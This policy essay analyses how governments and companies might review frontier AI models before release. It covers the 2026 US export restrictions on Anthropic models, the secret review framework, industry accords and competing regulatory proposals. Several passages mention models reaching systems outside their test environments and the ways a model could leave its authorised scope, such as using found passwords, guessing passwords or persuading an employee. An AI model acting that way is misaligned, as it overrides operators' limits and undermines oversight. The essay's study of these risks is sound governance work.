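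The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Accounts of the suspension's length therefore differ. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts the 18 days until the controls ended, while others count the 19 days until public access to Fable 5 returned.

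It is less clear what persuaded the government. Anthropic trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Another developer in the same position couldn't tell from this whether it needed a better filter, similar promises, or both.

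### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. The government was approving access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

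OpenAI mentioned only a request, not a legal order. Two weeks after the Fable letter, a request may have been enough.

OpenAI judged that Sol had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The government may have doubted OpenAI's finding or had a stricter threshold in mind. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The restricted period lasted two weeks, according to Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant.

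### The framework stays secret

The departments finished the review framework by their deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

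The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, according to some details leaked to Axios and relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). Models under review are kept in secure environments, and the developer's own staff have limited use of them for 30 days. The framework and the tests are classified. If the leak is accurate, the review leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release.

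The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They argued that the secrecy favoured the biggest companies because they knew something about the rules. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

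### Whether a missing standard means refusal

In late June, Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who worked on the administration's AI strategy, made the best-known argument against this kind of review in his Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*. Ball has a tie to OpenAI, which stood to gain from a faster process. The essay opens with a statement that it does not represent the company's views.

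Ball agreed that the risks were real and that the government had to do something, but he objected that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. An official who approved a dangerous model without a standard would have nothing to justify the decision with, so Ball thought the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard it was comfortable with. He doubted that it could write a good one soon, because the officials involved had little experience of frontier AI and had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him.

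Ball thought refusal would be expensive, since a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also thought it would hold back safety, because developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use their models.

The strongest version of this argument soon proved wrong. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, a month before the framework was due. Anthropic overcame the initial refusal by negotiating, but a developer with less money and fewer contacts in Washington might not have succeeded.

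Certifiers also normally withhold approval by default. The FAA does not approve a new aircraft until the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft meets the requirements, but the manufacturer can read those requirements before it builds anything. Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy the government after its model was already in use.

Two cases in one month are too few to show how much of the trouble came from the lack of a standard. Officials were also improvising the process, few of them knew the subject well, and relations with Anthropic were already bad. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. A properly staffed agency might apply secret conditions more consistently, and a hostile agency could misuse conditions even if they were published.

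### Public triggers and classified tests

De Mooy starts from the view that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process from official discretion. A governance process has published thresholds, deadlines, outcomes that outsiders can understand, and accountability. She turns these into questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The two cases of June 2026 do badly on all of them:

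| Question | What De Mooy asks for | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Public categories of capability, a standard of evidence and a procedure | The order left the threshold to a classified process |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a stated legal power | The Fable 5 letter applied "until further notice"; OpenAI could promise wider release only "in the coming weeks" |
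| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | The government approved organisations without publishing any criteria |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority | Anthropic got no detailed reasons and negotiated with the department that had restricted it |
| What does the public learn? | Prompt notice of restrictions, with reasons, and yearly statistics | The government did not publish the Fable 5 letter when it sent it |

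Her deadline rule is hard to reconcile with certification, in which a developer may not release a model while the certifier is still undecided. Allowing release by default once the deadline passes would protect developers from a slow or understaffed reviewer, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model whose review ran even a day late, unless the government could find a legal power to stop it.

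The White House does not seem to have explained publicly why it keeps the framework secret, but there is a reasonable case for hiding the tests. Published cyber tests could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about and how well it can detect them. Developers could also train a model to pass published tests without making it safer. Neither reason justifies hiding how long a review can last or how a developer can appeal.

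Kessler's testimony suggests that speed was another motive. An "is informed" letter doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. Skipping that step is useful in an emergency, but it also removes a check on hasty decisions.

De Mooy proposes a compromise, modelled on export controls, in which the government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review but keep the tests secret. Under those controls, it has for decades published the encryption strength or computer performance above which a product needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

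If the government published only the trigger for a review, a developer would know that its model faces one but not what the model must do to pass. For that, the government would also have to publish the readiness condition. One condition might be that the safeguards stop a user with ordinary skills from obtaining a working attack on fully updated software. The government could publish that condition and still classify the software, prompts and attacks it uses in the test.

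After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. This scale would have given the two sides specific measures to argue about in June, but somebody would still have to decide what score should stop a release.

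### The commitment of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a two-page document at the White House officially titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House also called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump described it as morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

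Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law.

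The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. The audit covers procedures rather than a model, and the commitment does not require companies to wait for it to finish before a release. A company could pass with weak controls if they worked as designed.

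One promise comes close to the scope condition. The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. But the commitment doesn't define "unintended" and sets no test or acceptable failure rate. If an operator forbids a model to access a database that the developer never considered, it isn't clear whether accessing it would break the promise.

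On 13 October the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). Londono called the commitment a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment doesn't limit the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5.

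## Who should write the readiness conditions

During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated for 18 days without a written condition that either side could cite. Somebody has to write the conditions, and that body can be separate from the one that can refuse a release. For aircraft, the FAA both writes the conditions and decides whether they are met. In the EU, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can take the model off the market.

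The candidates are a legislature, a public agency, a standards body (an organisation in which experts, many of them from industry, agree on technical rules), a private verifier that checks developers under a government licence, and the developer itself. They compare roughly as follows:

| Who writes | What it knows | What it is tempted to do | How fast it can revise a condition | To whom it answers |
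|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What the public will tolerate, but little about models | Pass vague wording, or react to the latest scandal | Usually years | Voters |
| Public agency | Classified intelligence and test results from several developers | Refuse anything it could take the blame for, or go easy on future employers | Months for guidance, often years for formal rules | Elected officials and the courts |
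| Standards body | The pooled experience of its members | Settle on what every member already does | Often years, less with a small expert board | Its members and funders, and any agency that oversees it |
| Licensed private verifier | Testing methods, and how its clients compare | Please the clients that choose and pay it | Weeks or months | Its clients and the government that licenses it |
| Developer | More than anyone else about its own model | Write a condition that its next model will pass | Days | Its board and investors |

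The developer's advantage in knowledge is smaller than it looks. Each developer knows its own models well, but an agency that tests every developer's models can see which safeguards fail across the industry. OpenAI concedes that the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers that no company can match.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

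That concession comes from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). OpenAI proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, develop safety standards and, once it had enough staff and equipment, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

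Under this plan, a developer that ignored an alarming finding would at least have to do so in public. But CAISI's standards would only be advice about the release. A body that can't refuse a release also has little reason to write a precise condition, because the developer can release the model whether or not it meets the condition. OpenAI later went further, calling for mandatory national regulation, with governments setting shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Such a bar would be close to a readiness condition, written by governments rather than the company.

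Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to have more power from the start. In his essay of 10 June, *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), he argued that it should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The accompanying legislative proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

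Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would write and follow its own safety framework. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review each report. A government agency would look for specific violations. Most concern the process, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluator with too little time or access. Only one concerns the model itself, and it applies when the developer, in its risk assessment, or the evaluator finds that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so in practice the developer and the evaluator would decide what it means as they apply the condition.

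Anthropic describes possible penalties that the agency could seek for violations: fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It also describes possible limits on the agency, which might have to go to court for each remedy and might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, if the agency's staff found a danger that the evaluator had missed, they could act on it only if the agency was also serving as an evaluator, which Anthropic hopes will eventually be possible. The proposal also doesn't tie the outside review to each release, so a new model could reach customers before any outsider had reviewed it.

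Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) summarised Amodei's position as support for an agency like the FAA that could block AI releases from the day it was set up. His essay is more tentative, because it would let governments start with a lighter approach and strengthen it later. It would also require an agency to treat equally capable models alike. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under a power that had no such requirement.

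In November Amodei moved closer to certification with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists among his proposals risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests backed by a government power to block, and safety thresholds for a company to meet before going further. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objected in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce a threshold until the necessary capability measures exist, and that Amodei admits they are still in development. This is a good objection to starting immediately, but someone would still have to develop the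 measures, and the companies would do it by default if no public body did.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would have a standards body write the readiness conditions. In July he proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The voluntary stage would be temporary, since ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes a requirement for frontier models to pass the body's assessment. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate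 a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

Hassabis proposed that a board of independent technical experts and open-source representatives lead the work and that companies supply most of the computers and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE. People who disagree about much else liked the proposal. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Fortune (2026) also cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design.

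*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the government write both the danger levels and the safeguards. Within six months, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would set a scale of hazard levels, similar to the Energy Department's for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the scope condition would clearly fit in it. The copy on the Washington Sun's website names no author or organisation, so readers can't judge whose interests the proposal serves.

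Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models. Yet the document doesn't clearly give them the power to refuse a commercial release. It requires independent testing before deployment only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closer to certification. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the NSA and the Defense Department, and the NSA would review each covered model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy anyway if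 the government missed its deadline.

| Proposal | Who writes the conditions | Who tests the model | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, as advice | CAISI and independent assessors | Only the developer |
| Anthropic, June | The developer, with an undefined legal limit of "significant risk" | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, after a listed violation |
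| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body | The same body | The body, once its assessment became compulsory |
| Unsigned framework, November | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Not stated for commercial models |
| Gottheimer and Lawler, November | The Commerce Department, with other agencies | The NSA | The NSA in effect, unless it missed the deadline |

Each company's proposal suits its own interests. OpenAI would keep the final decision on its own releases, and it wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI published its plan in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei says that Anthropic already does many of the things he wants to require, so the rules might cost its rivals more. But Anthropic's size thresholds would exempt small start-ups, which weakens the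 charge that it wants to shut out newcomers. A body that borrowed most of its computers and staff from industry would depend on the companies with the most to lend, including Google. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to look hardest at the parts where each company gives up the least.

Many advocacy groups don't think companies should write the rules at all. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to keep the states' right to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI, 2026). Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had reported on a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. Democrats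 will control Congress next year, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

### Private regulators under a public licence

A government that wants binding rules but lacks the expertise to write them could license private regulators to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes, and requires AI companies to buy regulation from a licensed firm. The regulators write the detailed rules, check their clients and compete for business, while the government audits them and can take away their licences.

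For the scope condition, the government might decide how often a model may act outside its authorised scope and how much harm it may do when it does. One private regulator might then rely on tests before release and another on constant monitoring. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to reward whichever method gives the same safety at a lower cost. A private regulator could also change its methods in weeks, without waiting for a legislature.

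The scheme works best when the government can count the outcomes. For example, the government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their clients' accident rates. With frontier models, it hopes that not even one pandemic will occur, so it would have to judge the regulators by their tests and reasoning. That would require much of the expertise it wanted the regulators to provide.

Companies would also be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. Anthropic worries about this in its proposal and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Random assignment would remove the temptation, but also the competition for clients that is supposed to produce better methods. A compromise would be to let private regulators compete for contracts from the government instead of from developers.

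California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, takes from this idea the use of private verifiers with public recognition. In the version introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. Lawmakers amended the bill before it became law, so the early version shows the thinking behind the law but is not a guide to its final terms. Unlike in a full regulatory market, developers under the early version could have chosen not to take part, and the legal defence was the reward for joining. That defence would have made a lenient verifier especially harmful to the public, because people harmed by a certified developer's AI could have found it harder to sue.

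### Late standards and weak company frameworks

Europe has tried leaving technical detail to standards bodies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to deliver the main standards by late 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the standards weren't ready.

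CEN and CENELEC work by consensus among national delegations, with rounds of drafting, comments and votes, so one determined group can slow the whole process. Their AI standards also cover a wide range of products, so a body that dealt with only a few frontier developers would have an easier task. The European Code of Practice suggests this, since independent experts wrote it in about ten months, only a little late. But they left the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to each developer. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running within months, which seems possible if it begins with voluntary tests. Agreeing on conditions that could stop a member's release would probably take longer.

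Developers write conditions much faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies share elements that a public author could build on, including thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, measures to protect model weights, and safeguards for deployment.

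In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria, based on risk management in hazardous industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a specification of the capabilities at which the company would pause development, or a systematic search for unknown risks.

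The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework. Stelling and colleagues also chose the criteria, so a reader who thinks numerical limits on risk are premature would give higher marks. Developers have published new documents since the scoring. But the missing number matters whatever the overall score, because it is the information a certifier would most need and a developer has the least reason to supply.

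Using these documents as law is also somewhat circular. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European Code, both of which largely let developers set the limit on risk.

### Capture by the regulated companies

An outside body might not write stricter conditions. Regulators can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they regulate. A certifier for frontier AI would be unusually vulnerable to capture because there are few developers, and they employ most of the people who understand the models and own most of the computers needed for testing. The FAA's reliance on manufacturers' employees raised the same concern after the 737 MAX crashes.

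Capture could make the conditions too strict as well as too lax. Desai accuses American developers of wanting barriers against cheaper Chinese models, which the developers would define themselves. An established company might welcome an expensive test that it could pass but a smaller rival could not afford.

Most of the replies concern money. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, making them disclose financial ties, and imposing a waiting period before they can take jobs with developers. These measures would give evaluators less financial reason to reach favourable findings. They would do less about assumptions evaluators share with developers, since an evaluator who has spent a career at AI companies may sincerely think the industry's usual practice is good enough.

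Brookings, a US research institute, called Hassabis's offer of a standards body self-serving but advised the G7 governments to accept it and make the standards enforceable. That would use the companies' knowledge without relying on their goodwill. It would work only if governments could change weak standards, and for that they would need some experts of their own. Gottheimer similarly thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

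Publishing the conditions would help against both kinds of capture, because outsiders could see if a limit was suspiciously easy for every current model to meet, or if only one company could meet it. They cannot check the US framework this way because it is classified.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts could disrupt several of these plans. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and judges are especially wary when Congress passes some of it to a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, so a federal agency might also have to review its refusals before they take effect.

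The usual solution is for the private body to propose and a public agency to decide. The Supreme Court accepted such an arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a telephone subsidy. A private company helped calculate what carriers had to pay, but the Federal Communications Commission kept final authority. An AI standards body could likewise draft conditions, with a public agency making the final decision.

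A public agency would still need authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear permission in a statute. A power to license frontier models would probably count as such a power. An executive order can't supply that permission, and Trump's order of June 2026 was expressly not an attempt to do so.

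Free speech is a harder problem because American courts rarely allow prior restraint, a rule that forbids publication without official permission. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code as a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could make a similar argument.

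The government could reply that it was regulating what a model does, not what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The scope condition fits this reasoning, since a model that breaks into a forbidden database is not expressing an opinion. A condition on what a chatbot may tell people would be much harder to defend, and a requirement like China's pass marks on political content would almost certainly be struck down.

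If a court did treat a release as speech, the approval procedure would matter as much as the readiness condition. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required such a board to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof. Certification puts that burden on the developer. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue to block a release would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, but the government would then have to prove that a model was dangerous, and it may be unable to do so before anyone has used the model.

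These limits, together with the weaknesses of each candidate, favour splitting the work. Congress would name the harms, decide how much risk is acceptable and create the power to refuse a release. A public agency would turn those decisions into conditions, publish them and revise them as models change. Standards bodies and private verifiers would propose test methods, and developers would contribute what they know but would not make the final decision. Australia announced a similar plan in November. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it would put the duties in law, have a new regulator enforce them, and have the country's AI Safety Institute give technical advice as global standards change.

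Britain has not gone that far. Its AI Security Institute is working with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements. A month later a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), whose list of gaps in British regulation begins with the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks. How much failure the public should have to accept is a political question that engineers cannot settle by measuring how often a model fails.

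## Turning a vague condition into requirements that can be tested

Once a legislature has decided how much failure to accept, someone still has to write that decision as a requirement that a developer can test a model against. "The model stays within the scope its operator has authorised" is too vague to test against, because it sets no limit on how often the model may fail and people could disagree about what counts as leaving the scope.

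Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test tasks and the model oversteps its permissions in four of them. (These figures, and those for the scope condition below, are invented.) The developer can't tell whether four is too many, or whether it should run another 10,000 tasks. It might spend months on unnecessary tests, or stop early and learn only after applying that the certifier expected more.

A vague condition also leaves the certifier with no written limit to point to. If it refuses the certificate, the developer will ask why four failures are disqualifying when a rival's model passed with six, and the refusal will look arbitrary even if it was right. Dean Ball pointed out that an approval would be just as hard to defend if the model later did serious damage.

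If the developer appeals, a court can check whether the certifier followed its own procedure and gave reasons. But the court has no standard for deciding whether a model that fails four times in 10,000 tasks stays within its scope. It would probably defer to the certifier, so the appeal would protect the developer only against procedural mistakes.

### What vague wording is good for

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules with principles using an example from driving. A rule forbids driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway, while a principle requires driving at a reasonable speed. The rule is easy to obey and enforce, but the principle covers conditions it doesn't mention, such as thick fog, in which 70 is too fast. A principle also leaves the details to the regulated company, which often knows more than the legislature about what would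 be safe.

Principles also last longer than numbers, which date quickly in this field. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to be a useful measure.

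The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in June 2026 and cut it to 43 problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems was faulty and no model could score on those, the best model of July 2025 would have solved fewer than a tenth of the sound ones, so most of the rise is real.

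A certifier might have required stricter safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on this set. In July 2025 no model would have come near that threshold, and 14 months later the threshold would not have helped distinguish between the strongest models. The certifier would also have based legal decisions on a set with many faulty problems.

Precise tests are also easier to cheat. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. A general duty to keep emissions low on the road would have been harder to evade but also harder to check.

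### Demonstrable, specific and comprehensive

Salvador sets three aims for a certification basis, and the certifier can check its wording against them. Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a testing method exists, or soon will, that reliably passes models that meet the requirement and fails models that don't. Each should also be as specific as possible, preferably with a number. The whole list should be comprehensive, so that a model that meets every requirement is ready for its planned release.

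Two rules from the US airworthiness code show what the first two tests look like in practice. A two-engine airliner with one engine failed must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, or 12 feet up for every 1,000 feet forward, once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. The power supply for each emergency light must keep it bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, in the worst surrounding conditions. A test pilot can measure the climb and a technician can time the lights. Engineers set both numbers after considering what could go wrong and how much performance would be enough.

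An aircraft could meet both rules and still have doors that jam. The code is comprehensive only because it is long, with thousands of detailed conditions for large airliners alone. Even those weren't enough for the A380, so the FAA added 32 special conditions, including one on the stairways between its two passenger decks and another on crashworthiness.

The more specific a requirement is, the less it covers. A certifier could replace the scope condition with "the model does not use passwords that it finds in files it was not told to open", which a developer could test in an afternoon. But the model might also leave its scope by guessing a password, exploiting a software flaw or persuading an employee to give it access. The certifier could write a requirement for each of these and many others, but the list would still contain only the methods somebody had thought of. The original wording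 covers every method, including those nobody has thought of, but it can't be tested. China's pass marks have the same weakness as the narrower requirements, since they are specific and demonstrable but mainly cover content.

### Principles first, or rules first

Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and would choose a point on it separately for each requirement. A requirement can be more specific if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. It should be more specific if companies need legal certainty or have reasons to interpret a principle in their own favour. Wording usually gets more specific as it moves from legislation to regulations and then to technical standards, which are often easier to revise.

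For frontier AI, they recommended starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would watch closely how developers interpreted that duty, and governments would add rules as good practice emerged. They favored this approach because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new. They also argued that regulators find it easier to judge a developer's safety measures than to prescribe them, and that the few frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. They acknowledged that a regime with more rules might be better if some of these assumptions were wrong.

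The last two assumptions fit certification badly. A company unsure what an ordinary principle requires can go ahead and argue about it later, but a developer that needs certification can't release its model until the certifier is satisfied, so uncertainty does it much more harm. The certifier also has to explain its refusals. After a few of them, its explanations amount to a set of rules that only the refused developers know in full, so it might as well publish the rules in advance.

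The risks are still poorly understood, so the certifier needs to be able to revise its requirements. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules written by their own experts. They moved towards principles from the 1990s, after it had become clear that the rules, which many people considered too burdensome, had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that, unlike AI regulators, those regulators started out knowing more than the industry.

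For the scope condition, the certifier could keep the general wording as the binding requirement and put the numbers in published guidance. The FAA does something similar with advisory circulars, which tell applicants how to show compliance with a rule. Developers would know what was enough, and the certifier could revise a figure without new legislation.

### Where the numbers come from

The certifier would still need a reason to choose one number over another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, that makes a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a model might not be allowed to add more than a set number of percentage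 points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Several industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from the main hazards to 0.0001, according to *Certified Safe*.

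Nobody could test the aviation figure directly, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts and from how the parts back each other up. A developer can't do the same calculation for a model, because nobody knows how to divide a trained model into parts with known failure rates.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they deal with the harm itself. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a developer to persuade itself, after seeing its results, that the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't commit the developer to safeguards that may soon be out of date. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit would tempt developers to produce low ones.

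They therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds but using risk thresholds to help set them. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how a model could cause harm, and work out which capability would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Testers would look for that capability. This order seems right, because a capability threshold set without the first step may be easy to measure and still allow far too much risk.

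### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Regulators don't always need one exact limit. British safety law requires many companies to keep risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and courts have applied that phrase for decades. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted it to mean that a company must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

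Britain's nuclear regulator combines this standard with numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that it considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

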